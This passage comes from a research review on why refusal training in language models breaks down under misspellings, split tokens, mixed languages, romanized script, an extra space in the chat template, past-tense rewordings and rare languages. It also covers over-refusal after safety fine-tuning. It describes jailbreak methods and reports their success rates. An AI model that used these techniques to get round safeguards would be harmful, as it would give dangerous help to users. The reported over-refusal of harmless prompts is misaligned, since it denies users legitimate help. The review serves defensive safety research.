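Aswal and Jaiswal's plots can also hide the influence of a misspelled word, because they leave out every token with a score between −0.20 and 0.20. Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, which means that the scores of all tokens add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the uninformative one. Suppose, with invented figures, that "garden" has a score of 0.40 as one token. If a misspelling splits it into four tokens that share this influence equally, each has a score of 0.10 and none would be plotted, although the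 word matters as much as before. Adding up the scores of each word's tokens would have avoided this.

Completeness also means that when a request raises the probability of refusal only slightly, its tokens' scores add up to a small total. Unless the scores are rescaled, they will tend to be lower whenever refusal fails, whatever the cause. Low scores may therefore be a result of the failure rather than its cause.

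Even a careful attribution analysis would be limited evidence. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that methods of this type can fail to do better than random guessing when used to infer how a model behaves. They add that running the model many times on suitable inputs can work better. Here, that would mean changing one word at a time and counting refusals.

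### Where the signal stops transferring

Aswal and Jaiswal also trained a probe at each layer of Llama 3 to tell the harmful English requests from the harmless ones. They then applied the probes, without retraining, to the mixed and misspelled versions of both.

On English text, the probes were about 99 percent accurate at every layer. On misspelled text, accuracy started at about 50 percent, which is chance, rose to about 99 percent at layers 7 to 17, and fell back to about 50 percent at layers 24 to 32. Aswal and Jaiswal interpret layer 17 as a boundary. In their reading, the model represents a misspelled request much like an English one up to that layer, which would explain why it understands the request. After that layer, they think the features that refusal depends on no longer carry over from English to misspelled text.

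The recovery by layer 7 fits the earlier evidence that models rebuild broken words in their first layers. It also makes the simplest form of the segmentation explanation less likely. If splitting the words kept the model from recognizing the harmful meaning, a probe in the middle layers should not be able to find it. The failure seems to happen after the model has recovered the meaning.

But the probes were never tested on mixed requests with ordinary spelling, so the collapse in the late layers could come from the Hindi. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, give a reason to suspect this. They prompted Llama 2 models to produce single words in other languages and decoded the most likely word after each layer. In the middle layers this was often the English word. The internal vectors moved into a region specific to the input language only in the last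 layers. If Llama 3 behaves similarly, a probe trained on English could fail in those layers on any Hindi text, whether or not the model refuses it.

Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, found that a different probe still worked on mixed-language text. Singh trained probes on English to detect when a model's answer was wrong, then tested them on mixed Hindi and English. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe at layer 19 scored 0.92 on AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe at layer 27 of 28 scored 0.93. At first sight, this suggests that mixing didn't cause the collapse.

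AUROC, however, depends only on how a probe ranks the examples, while accuracy also depends on the threshold for labeling a request harmful. If Hindi shifted every vector by the same amount, the probe could label every request harmless. Its accuracy would fall to 50 percent if half the requests were harmful, but its ranking, and therefore its AUROC, would stay the same. The late layers may therefore still separate harmful from harmless misspelled requests. Training a probe on the misspelled text itself would show whether they do.

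It is also uncertain how far these probes measure harmfulness. The harmless requests came from a general collection of instructions and were rewritten by a fine-tuned model. Aswal and Jaiswal wrote the harmful versions themselves, so the two sets differ in subject and probably in style. Vocabulary alone may have been enough to tell them apart, since the English probes were almost perfect even at the earliest layers, before the model had done much to combine the words.

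### Retraining the later layers

Aswal and Jaiswal also tested the boundary by intervening in the model. They froze Llama 3 up to layer 17 and trained the remaining layers on pairs of English and misspelled requests, with the original model's response to the English version as the target. This is a form of consistency training. The quantity they minimized had two parts:

L = α × (1 − cos(h_English, h_misspelled)) + β × τ² × KL(p_English ‖ p_misspelled).

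The first part is small when the internal vectors h for the two versions point in the same direction. In the second part, p stands for the model's probabilities for the next token, KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and τ is a constant that smooths the probabilities. The training used no examples labelled as refusals. If the model already refused a request in English, matching that output meant refusing the misspelled version too.

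They tested the result on misspelled versions of 521 AdvBench requests, which fine-tuned models had produced. They also trained with each part of the formula alone.

| Training | Success (%) | Relevance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 94 |
| Matching internal vectors and outputs | 22 | 91 |
| Matching outputs only | 19 | 86 |
| Matching internal vectors only | 40 | 42 |

The full training cut success by more than half and brought the probes in the later layers back to between 90 and 99 percent. Aswal and Jaiswal take this as causal evidence for the boundary at layer 17. The last row is hard to reconcile with that reading, because matching the internal vectors also restored the probes, yet success fell only from 46 to 40 percent and most of the answers became irrelevant. The signal that the probes detect can therefore return without restoring refusal, so its disappearance is probably not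 what stopped the model from refusing. Aswal and Jaiswal acknowledge that restoring the probes is not enough, but still regard the divergence in the late layers as the explanation.

The intervention also doesn't isolate tokenization as the cause. The tokenizer and first layers were unchanged, so the later layers received the same fragmented words, processed in the same way, and learned to refuse most of the requests. Enough information about the harm must have survived the fragmentation. Wolf and colleagues concluded something similar about retokenized requests after restoring refusal by adding a single direction to a model's activations. The coverage and segmentation explanations both predict that such training will help. Training on mixed Hindi and English requests with ordinary spelling, then testing on misspelled ones, would have been more informative.

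Aswal and Jaiswal report no test of over-refusal, and the relevance score can't replace one because it ignores refusals.

### Mixed languages without the misspellings

Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, tested language mixing without deliberate misspellings. Each request took its grammar and about 60 percent of its words from one of ten languages, and the remaining words from English. GPT-4o judged whether the replies were harmful. On general requests, mixing raised the average attack success rate from 9 to 68 percent on a small Phi model, from 28 to 49 percent on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 18 to 72 percent on Mistral 7B. Native speakers who checked a sample disagreed with GPT-4o on 17 percent of the Hindi replies and 20 percent of the Bengali ones, too few to explain the increases on Phi and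 Mistral.

They also found the drop in attribution that Aswal and Jaiswal put down to the tokenizer breaking words up. In one example, an English word's attribution score fell from 0.87 to 0.41 in the mixed version, even though its spelling stayed the same. The tokenizer presumably split the word the same way both times, so a sensitive word can lose influence without being split differently.

Their analysis of many requests compared ranks instead of raw scores. The most influential word in a request gets the value 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on, and the loss is the difference between a word's values in the English and mixed versions. The loss for sensitive words was largest when the English request led to a safe reply and the mixed one to a harmful reply. When both replies were safe, or both harmful, the ranks changed little. Aswal and Jaiswal's selection ruled out this comparison,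 which ties the loss more closely to the failures. It still can't show whether the loss causes the harmful replies or results from them, because the scores measure influence on the reply the model gave, and the words that lead to a refusal need not be the ones that shape a harmful answer.

Banerjee and colleagues then changed the requests directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. They ranked the words in each English request by how much removing each one lowered a toxicity score, translated only the top-ranked words, and asked Mistral for an answer in mixed language. With Bengali, fully mixed requests succeeded 64 percent of the time. The rate was 28 percent after translating only the most toxic word and 18 percent after translating the top two, about the same as for plain English. Translating milder words instead gave an average success rate of about 64 percent across the ten languages,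 close to the 72 percent for full mixing.

Replacing the sensitive words with translations weakened refusal the least, but it should have weakened refusal the most if refusal depended mainly on recognizing a few such words as whole English tokens. Translation may have removed some of the harm from the requests. In one printed example, the Bengali replacement is milder than the English word. The request for a mixed-language answer may also matter, because it is hard to see how translating a single mild word could by itself raise attack success from 18 to 64 percent.

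Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Minionese*. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same structure and translated only the words that differed, leaving the rest in English. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 85 percent of these requests with Zulu words and 82 percent with Yoruba words. Translating the whole stretch of harmful words may preserve the meaning better than replacing them one at a time. But Ifebi and colleagues counted a reply as a success whenever a classifier did not label it a refusal, so a confused answer to a half-understood request would count.

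They also translated the requests fully into Hindi. Llama 3.1 failed to refuse 15 percent of them in the usual Hindi script and 99 percent after a program converted the same sentences to Latin letters. This change of script altered the tokens completely without adding English words or deliberate misspellings. It also produced text that is probably very rare in safety training. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) reports that most models it tested scored below 50 percent at detecting toxic content in Indian languages written in Latin letters and mixed with English.

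Unlike some other experiments, *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) found that attacks succeeded less often in Latin letters than in native scripts. It gave 12 models requests in South Asian languages and required a decision in a fixed format. Average attack success was 76 percent in the native scripts and 42 percent in Latin letters, and its correlation with measures of tokenization was only about 0.3. However, the requests were harmless tasks wrapped in manipulative instructions, so the results are weak evidence about the refusal of harmful requests.

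*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that models use much the same internal direction for refusal in every language, but in many languages they separate harmful from harmless requests poorly at the layer where refusal is triggered. *SpeechJBB* (2026) found that switching languages within spoken requests also weakens refusal, including in several models that do well on multilingual reasoning. Like the speech attacks in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, these failures involve no misspelling. Gaps in safety training are the obvious candidate for a cause, and they would explain the first increase in Aswal and Jaiswal's table at least as well as tokenization does. The further increase with misspelling on GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 is the part of their evidence that tokenization could still explain.

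## Broken-up sensitive words and training data that includes them

Li and colleagues tested the segmentation explanation most directly. They treated it as a chain of causes in which a character edit breaks up a sensitive word, the broken-up word weakens the model's tendency to refuse, and nothing in the safety data has prepared the model for such words. They checked each link on five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen 3, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, and then added requests with broken-up words to the training data. The evidence supported the chain fairly well, but the added training data mostly failed to fix the problem.

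### The first token of the reply

Refusals tend to open with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so the first token of a reply largely determines the rest. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that in two common methods of refusal training, the model learns almost entirely from the first few tokens of the reply.

Li and colleagues used a program to search for edits that break up safety-relevant words. It found edits that flipped the refusal signal at the first token for 80 to 100 percent of the HarmBench requests that a model had refused. Only 48 percent of these flips led to a harmful answer, ranging from 29 to 65 percent across models. Multiplying the two figures gives a harmful answer for roughly 40 to 50 percent of the refused requests. Counting only first-token flips would have made that rate look about twice as high. When a flip didn't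 lead to a harmful answer, the model may have started to comply and then declined, misread the request, or rambled.

The gap at the first token also predicted the model's behavior unevenly. Li and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.84 for all models together, but it ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The program chose its edits for their effect, so these rates don't measure what ordinary typos do. In David and colleagues' experiment, ordinary typos changed the decision in only 9 percent of cases.

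### Sensitive words and harmless ones

An edit anywhere in a request makes the text look odd. To test whether it matters that the edited word is sensitive, an experimenter can make the same number of edits to other words and compare the results. If "garden" were the sensitive word in "Which spade suits a small garden?", one version would misspell "garden" and the other "spade". If any oddness were enough to get past refusal training, both versions should succeed equally often.

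Li and colleagues made targeted edits and found that the disruption comes from the safety words. This confirms a prediction of the segmentation explanation and counts against the simplest version of the coverage explanation, in which all unfamiliar text is equally dangerous. It doesn't rule out a more careful version, in which refusal training teaches a model to react to certain words in their usual spelling and only unfamiliar forms of those words are dangerous.

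The control also can't separate the effect of spelling from the effect of tokenization, because misspelling a sensitive word changes both the spelling and the tokens. Banerjee and colleagues' translation experiment complicates the comparison, because replacing the most toxic words weakened refusal less than replacing milder ones.

### Where the refusal signal fails

To locate the failure inside the models, Li and colleagues used activation patching. In this method, an experimenter runs the model on the clean request and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs it on the broken-up request, replaces the activations at one layer with the saved ones, and lets the later layers continue. If the model now refuses, the saved activations contained something needed for refusal that the broken-up request had not produced.

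A common way to express the result is

recovery = (patched − broken) / (clean − broken),

where each term is the model's preference for refusing over complying at the first token. Suppose, with invented figures, that this preference is +4 on the clean request and −2 on the broken-up one. If patching layer 10 raises it to −1.4, the recovery is 10 percent. If patching layer 25 raises it to +3.4, the recovery is 90 percent.

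Li and colleagues located the disrupted signal in about the last 30 percent of the layers, or roughly from layer 23 onward in the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. In a closely related model, the accuracy of Aswal and Jaiswal's probes fell to chance at layer 24. Both results suggest that the model has already recovered much of the request's meaning by the time refusal fails.

Patching can make late layers look more important than they are, however. A model computes its next token from the last layer's state at the final position, so replacing that whole state with the one from the clean run always reproduces the clean output, wherever the failure began. The earliest layer at which patching works is therefore more informative than the layer with the highest recovery, but even the earliest layer may only show when information about the request reaches the final position.

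The same caution applies to *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), which examined a model that had lost some of its refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data. Copying the final layer's activation from the safe version into this model restored 96.9 percent of the preference for refusing. A more revealing measurement showed that the refusal signal still rose through the damaged model's later layers, but the signal for complying rose earlier and higher. A broken-up word might likewise leave the refusal signal in place but too weak to outweigh the signal for complying.

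*Represented but misread* (2026) exchanged activations between a base model and its fine-tuned version. Exchanging them at the tokens of a text changed nothing, but doing so at the question after the text transferred the whole difference in behavior. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how the model used its representation of the text, not the representation itself. A similar experiment on broken-up requests could show whether the fault lies in the model's representation of the word or in how later positions use it. The positions wouldn't match exactly, since a one-token word may be split into four, but the experimenter could copy the activations from the intact word to the last piece of the broken-up one, where the model combines the pieces.

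### What the safety data lacks

Li and colleagues scanned 30,000 examples from three public safety datasets and found no deliberately fragmented prompts. To check that the scan could detect such prompts, they included a set of them as a positive control. The scan found at least 99 percent of these when the fragmentation was as heavy as in the attacks.

If the examples were a random sample of a larger collection, finding none in 30,000 would make it unlikely that more than about one in 10,000 is fragmented. But companies rarely publish all their safety data, so the scan can't show what the developers of these five models used. The absence of fragmented prompts also fits the coverage and segmentation explanations equally well. A scan for requests in unusual fonts might have found none either.

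### Adding broken-up requests to refusal training

If the missing data is the problem, the obvious remedy is to add it, as translation researchers did when they trained on misspelled sentences. Li and colleagues tried this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization (DPO), training 55 versions of the models in all.

Where SFT uses a single target reply, DPO uses a pair of replies to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss for a request x with refusal r and harmful answer h is

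L = −log σ(β × [log(π(r | x) / π₀(r | x)) − log(π(h | x) / π₀(h | x))]).

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under a frozen reference copy, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the harmful answer, compared with their starting probabilities.

No DPO setup reliably closed the gap on the three model families where Li and colleagues had ruled out pool size as a confounding factor. To count as reliable, a result had to hold across random seeds and across pools of prompts. This requirement matters because a few of the dozens of trained models may succeed by luck.

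One possible reason is that DPO can reduce its loss without making a refusal more likely. Suppose the refusal's probability falls from 2 to 1 percent while the harmful answer's falls from 10 to 0.1 percent. The bracket in the formula rises from 0 to about 3.9, so the loss falls even though the model is now half as likely to give that refusal. The lost probability goes to replies outside the pair, some of which may also be harmful. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) identifies both this weakness and a slowdown in learning once the bracket is large. With β at 0.1, an example has a weight of 0.5 at the start of training and less than 0.01 once the bracket reaches 50.

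SFT closed the gap on three of the five families, but only through what Li and colleagues call global collapse, in which the models also refused more harmless prompts. They conclude that the missing data is necessary but not sufficient, at least with their training method. Their evidence that it isn't sufficient is stronger than their evidence that it's necessary. No version repaired refusal selectively, so the experiment can't show what a selective repair would need.

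### Telling repair from general refusal

Li and colleagues propose a paired diagnostic called Conv-Benign to distinguish selective repair from global collapse. The following table uses invented refusal rates, in percent, to show how harmless prompts help to tell the two apart. It covers a model before training and three possible outcomes afterward.

| Outcome | Harmful, clean | Harmful, broken up | Harmless, clean | Harmless, broken up |
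|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 98 | 50 | 4 | 4 |
| Selective repair | 98 | 95 | 4 | 6 |
| Refuses broken-up text | 98 | 95 | 5 | 85 |
| Refuses most things | 99 | 95 | 75 | 85 |

Attack success depends only on the two harmful columns, in which the three trained models look almost the same. Many researchers also check harmless prompts in ordinary spelling. *DOG-DPO* (2026), for example, used the safe prompts of XSTest to show that its lower attack success didn't come from refusing more of everything. That check would expose the model in the last row but not the one above it. The model above it has learned to treat broken-up words as a sign of harm, which shows up only in the last column.

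According to *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), researchers usually measure over-refusal on ordinary prompts and test encoded attacks with harmful content, so they seldom test harmless content written in the form of an attack.

### What harmless examples change

Over-refusal also appears after safety training on attacks that involve no misspelling. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, sampled 64 replies from two Llama models to each of 5,000 prompts that used role-play, hypothetical scenarios and similar disguises. For each model, they kept the roughly 2,400 prompts that produced harmful answers only some of the time and ranked them by how often they did so. They then fine-tuned each model on the hardest half, using one of its own safe replies as the target.

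In a second version, they alternated these prompts one for one with harmless prompts that were disguised in the same ways and paired with helpful answers. They trained a control group of models only on ordinary harmless prompts. The table gives percentages on held-out prompts.

| Training | 8B: attack success | 8B: refuses disguised harmless | 8B: refuses plain harmless | 3B: attack success | 3B: refuses disguised harmless | 3B: refuses plain harmless |
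|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 | 20.1 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 12.8 | 32.4 | 4.7 | 11.8 | 17.6 | 4.1 |
| Hardest attacks | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 | 1.1 | 90.0 | 55.1 |
| Hardest attacks and disguised harmless prompts | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 | 3.4 | 66.2 | 19.0 |

Training on attacks alone nearly eliminated harmful answers, but the models then refused most harmless prompts that looked like attacks and many that didn't. Adding the harmless half of the training data reduced these refusals considerably and raised attack success by two or three points. The models still refused disguised harmless prompts far more often than before training. Replacing the hardest attacks with a random half of the pool lowered the refusal rate for disguised harmless prompts further, to 30 percent on the larger model, but raised attack success to 7.9 percent.

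*CHASE* (2026) trained a model against attacks that another model had discovered, and also found that the trained model tended to refuse harmless prompts that resembled the attacks in form. It refused more than 70 percent of harmless prompts in categories such as figurative language and the privacy of fictional characters, but answered most factual ones.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) explain how refusal spreads to harmless prompts in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. Let m(x) be the log-probability of a refusal to a harmless prompt x minus that of a helpful answer. One small training step on harmful prompts changes it by about

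η × ⟨g_refusal − g_answer, g_harmful⟩,

where η is the step size, g_refusal and g_answer are the gradients (directions of steepest increase in the loss) for those two replies to x, and g_harmful is the average gradient from the harmful prompts. The angle brackets are a dot product, which is large when two directions agree. If learning to refuse harmful prompts resembles learning to refuse x more than learning to answer it, refusal of x becomes more likely. In Llama 2, Chen and colleagues found that the gradients from harmful prompts point in similar directions, so their effects add up.

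The harmless examples therefore have to resemble the harmful ones closely enough to counteract this. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how much the resemblance matters. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful training request and keep the rest. For instance, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. They compared 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They started from a Llama 3 model with most refusals removed and trained it with either SFT or reinforcement learning that rewarded replies for passing a rule-based check.

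| Method | Harmless examples | Refuses school mathematics | Refuses everyday requests | Refuses harmless requests on sensitive topics | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0 | 5 | 10 | 86 |
| SFT | 22,000 general | 96 | 57 | 96 | 1 |
| SFT | 248 matched | 1 | 21 | 56 | 8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 22,000 general | 0 | 7 | 67 | 8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 248 matched | 0 | 4 | 18 | 25 |

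With SFT, a model trained on thousands of ordinary instructions refused almost every school mathematics problem, while one trained on 248 well-chosen examples refused about 1 percent. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so the exact rates are rough, but a difference of 95 points is too large for that to explain.

For misspelled requests, the matched examples would be harmless requests with words broken up in the same way.

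### Adapters, data or objective

Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to one training method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) with a rank of 16. LoRA freezes a model's weights and learns a small correction to some of them. For a weight matrix W, the model uses W plus a scaled product BA, where B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, the correction contains about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. A correction this small might be able to raise refusal in general but not to separate harmful broken-up requests from harmless ones.

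Other results suggest that the adapter alone is unlikely to cause the extra refusals. Gupta and colleagues used rank 16 throughout, and their control models refused barely more plain harmless prompts than before, so the attack data caused the jump. Chen and colleagues also used rank 16, with only 200 harmful, 200 ordinary harmless and 100 borderline examples. Their method removes the part of the borderline examples' gradients that overlaps with those of the harmful examples, and it trains the model to represent the two groups differently. Llama 2 7B went from answering 26 percent of a difficult set of harmless prompts to answering 77 percent, while its score on one safety test stayed at 96 percent. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) and *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) also report that adapters can teach refusal with little loss of general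 ability.

These studies used ordinary spelling, so broken-up text may still need a larger correction. The location of the adapter may matter too, because a signal that fails late in the network can be easier to repair earlier. When Chen and colleagues trained layers 12 to 22 of Llama 2, it answered 77 percent of the difficult harmless prompts. When they instead trained only the last 30 percent of the layers, as Li and colleagues' patching results might suggest, it answered 56 percent.

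The training objective clearly has some effect. With the same general examples, Xue and colleagues' model refused 96 percent of mathematics problems after SFT and none after reinforcement learning. But with matched examples, attacks also succeeded about three times as often after reinforcement learning as after SFT, so part of reinforcement learning's advantage may come from refusing fewer requests of every kind. *Objective Matters* (2026) found that when models were fine-tuned on harmless data, the choice of objective hardly affected safety in small runs but became important in larger ones.

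The training data is the most likely cause, because changing only the harmless examples greatly changed over-refusal in both Gupta's and Xue's experiments. Repeating Li and colleagues' SFT with equal numbers of harmful and harmless broken-up requests, once with adapters and once with all weights trainable, would test this directly. Gupta's results suggest that this mixture would reduce the collapse but not eliminate it.

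Consistency training can also supply the harmless half, since it trains the model to answer altered harmless requests as it answers the clean ones. Wolf and colleagues tested it for over-refusal and report a better trade-off than Li and colleagues found with SFT.

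## Edits and rewordings that do not break words into pieces

If refusal fails on misspelled requests because the tokenizer breaks up the words, models should keep refusing as long as the words stay whole. The images and recordings in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* are evidence against a strict version of this claim. Refusal also fails on ordinary text when an extra space follows the request, when the request asks about the past, and when it is in a less common language. Typos can also disturb a model without increasing the number of tokens.

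### Typos that keep the number of tokens

David and colleagues measured how far a typo moves a model's internal state. They took 100 ordinary prompts of 100 to 300 words and replaced letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, using only typos that left the word with as many tokens as before. Then they compared the model's activation vector at that position with and without the typo. For two vectors x and x′, the angle θ between them satisfies

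cos θ = (x · x′) / (‖x‖ × ‖x′‖).

An angle of 0 degrees means the vectors point the same way, and 90 degrees means they have no direction in common. The average angle was between 43 and 56 degrees in all three models, with no clear trend from early to late layers. The vectors kept about the same length, so a typo that turned them by an angle θ moved them by 2 sin(θ/2) times that length, or 73 to 94 percent of it.

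A typo can therefore strongly disturb a model without adding tokens. Some of this disturbance is expected because the typo puts a different token in the same position, as when "garden" becomes "harden". David and colleagues did not measure the angle for typos that split a word into more tokens, so it is unknown whether those would move the vectors further.

About ten tokens after the typo, the disturbance had fallen below 15 percent of its original size. This matters because the model starts its reply from the end of the user's message. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a keyboard slip ten tokens before the end turned the final vector by 4.7 degrees, compared with an average of 34.6 degrees between two different prompts. A missing space at the same distance, which does change where the text is cut, turned it by 3.4 degrees. Replacing the final question mark with a slash turned it by 26.4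 degrees. In this small comparison, the position of an edit mattered more than whether it changed the cuts. Two typos left up to twice the disturbance of one.

These angles don't measure refusal, because they show how far a vector has moved but not in which direction, and refusal seems to depend on one particular direction. When David and colleagues asked Llama for the capital of "Crance", the final vector turned by 44.2 degrees and the model still answered Paris. When a harmful request had a typo in every second word, the final vector turned by 45.8 degrees and the model stopped refusing.

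David and colleagues also trained a probe on Llama's final vector to detect malicious prompts. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, it detected 97.4 percent of malicious prompts in clean text and 85.4 percent after about three small slips near the end. When they added about 30 tokens of neutral text after the prompt and retrained the probe at the end of that text, the drop shrank from 12 points to 0.6. The model evidently still had the information, and the slips had mainly disturbed the position the probe originally read. Some of the slips may have changed the tokenization, but they did not separate that effect from the rest.

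### An extra space after the request

Chat software places each request in a template that ends with a label opening the model's turn. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) added one space after that label and left the request unchanged. They sent 100 requests from AdvBench to eight open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as harmful, a rule that agreed with their own reading in 74 of 80 sampled replies.

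| Model | Harmful replies, normal template (%) | Harmful replies, extra space (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 3 | 100 |
| Guanaco | 36 | 100 |
| ChatGLM | 8 | 62 |
| Mistral | 21 | 58 |
| Falcon | 73 | 84 |
| MPT | 15 | 21 |
| Llama 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Llama 2 | 0 | 0 |

Lin and colleagues count six of the eight models as affected, but Falcon and MPT barely rose above their normal rates, so the effect is clear in only four. In the later conference version, Lin and colleagues (2025) also report a rise from 0 to 37 percent for a larger model, Qwen2 with 72 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unaffected by the space but answered 28 percent of the requests when they added the character "1" instead. All of these models are now old. The attack also requires control of the template or the start of the reply, which an ordinary chat user doesn't have.

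Lin and colleagues start their explanation with the tokenizer, which usually merges a space with the word that follows it, so a space is seldom a token of its own. When a space was a separate token in 10,000 samples of web text, a number followed it at least 96 percent of the time with five of the six tokenizers they compared. A model that has learned this pattern will tend to write a number after a lone space, and a reply that opens with "1." is more likely to continue as a list of instructions than as a refusal.

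Vicuna, Guanaco and Mistral fit this explanation well. They never opened a reply with a number under the normal template, but did so 82 to 98 percent of the time after the extra space. ChatGLM fits it badly, because most of its replies still opened with a letter even though its rate of harmful replies rose by 54 percentage points.

Llama 2 already starts every reply with a space, which may be why adding another did no harm. To test this, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 instructions, adding a space token in front of the examples for one copy. After an extra space, that copy answered 23 percent of the harmful requests, compared with 99 percent for the other. Other punctuation marks still got harmful requests past the copy trained with the space.

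This is evidence for a different tokenizer account from the segmentation explanation. The tokenizer's merges determine which tokens are rare and what usually follows them, and a rare token can steer a reply away from refusal even when every word of the request is intact. A misspelled word also produces short, unusual tokens, but they normally come well before the reply begins, so the same mechanism may not apply. The added token doesn't have to be rare, since adding the common word "Sure" made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer 68 percent of the requests, more than any single character did. These additions all affect the opening of the reply, which largely determines whether the model refuses.

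### Questions about the past

A change of tense leaves the spelling correct. "How do I prune a rose?" becomes "How did people prune roses?", which consists of common words that a tokenizer would not be expected to split. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each of 100 harmful requests as a question about the past in 20 different ways. They counted a request as successful if GPT-4 judged any of the 20 replies harmful. They repeated the experiment with questions about the future. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded.

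| Model | Direct request | Past, 20 attempts | Future, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 74 | 59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 |

Allowing twenty attempts raises the rates, but GPT-4o answered 57 percent of the requests on the first rewording, so repeated trials can't explain most of the jump from 1 percent to 88 percent. With a second judge, Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o's final rate was 65 percent.

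Training on the missing kind of request helped, as the coverage explanation predicts. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, paired with refusals and mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 2 percent of the mixture, the success rate fell from 74 to 24 percent, while refusals of harmless but borderline requests rose from 3 to 6 percent. When they made up 5 percent, no past-tense request succeeded, but the model refused 22 percent of the borderline requests.

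Rewording a request as history also makes it look more innocent, so form alone does not explain these failures. OpenAI's o1 models sometimes generated reasoning that a past-tense request might be harmful, then answered because it was about history. *PAST2HARM* (2026), which tested multimodal models, found that mechanically changing the verbs was much less effective than having a language model rewrite the whole request, so the framing evidently matters as well as the tense.

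Grammatical form seems to have some effect of its own. In *Mood Matters*, harmful requests phrased as commands or statements had the highest refusal rates, at 100 and 98 percent. Harmless prompts in those two forms also had the highest refusal rates, at 25 and 30 percent. That would be odd if the other forms lowered refusal only by making a request sound more innocent.

One of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's results favors the idea behind the segmentation explanation. Past-tense requests succeeded less often in categories such as harassment and disinformation, and the two researchers suggest that requests in those categories contain more telltale words. If so, recognizable words help a model refuse, and breaking them up could make it less likely to refuse.

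Newer models are still vulnerable to past-tense rewordings. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, used them as one of their baselines on 11 models. On 100 harmful requests, the rewordings succeeded 57 percent of the time on average, including 45 percent on GPT-5 and 61 percent on o3. They report no rate for the direct requests, and their judge counted an answer as a success if it contained any information that could plausibly be misused, so the figures may overstate the harm. They also asked each model to screen the requests for harmful motives before answering. On average, the models let 75 percent of the past-tense versions through.

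Said and Sani (2025) do include direct requests in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*. They wrote 60 requests about local crimes and abuses in Nigeria, each in English and Hausa and in several tenses, and sent them to three models released in late 2025. The table gives the percentage of replies that an automated judge rated safe.

| Model | English, present | English, past | Hausa, present | Hausa, past |
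|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 62 | 17 | 30 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27 | 8 | 33 | 17 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 40 | 15 | 48 | 22 |

The models gave many unsafe replies even to direct requests, probably because the set includes milder subjects, such as cheating in exams, and the judge followed a strict rubric. Asking about the past lowered the share of safe replies in all six comparisons. Asking about the future raised it from 40 to 57 percent on average. In 2024, by contrast, questions about the future had got past refusal more often than direct requests did.

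### Less common languages

A translated request keeps its meaning and can be spelled correctly. In 2023, Yong and colleagues got GPT-4 to answer 79 percent of harmful requests by translating them into languages with little training data. The rate for widely used languages was below 15 percent, according to a systematic review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

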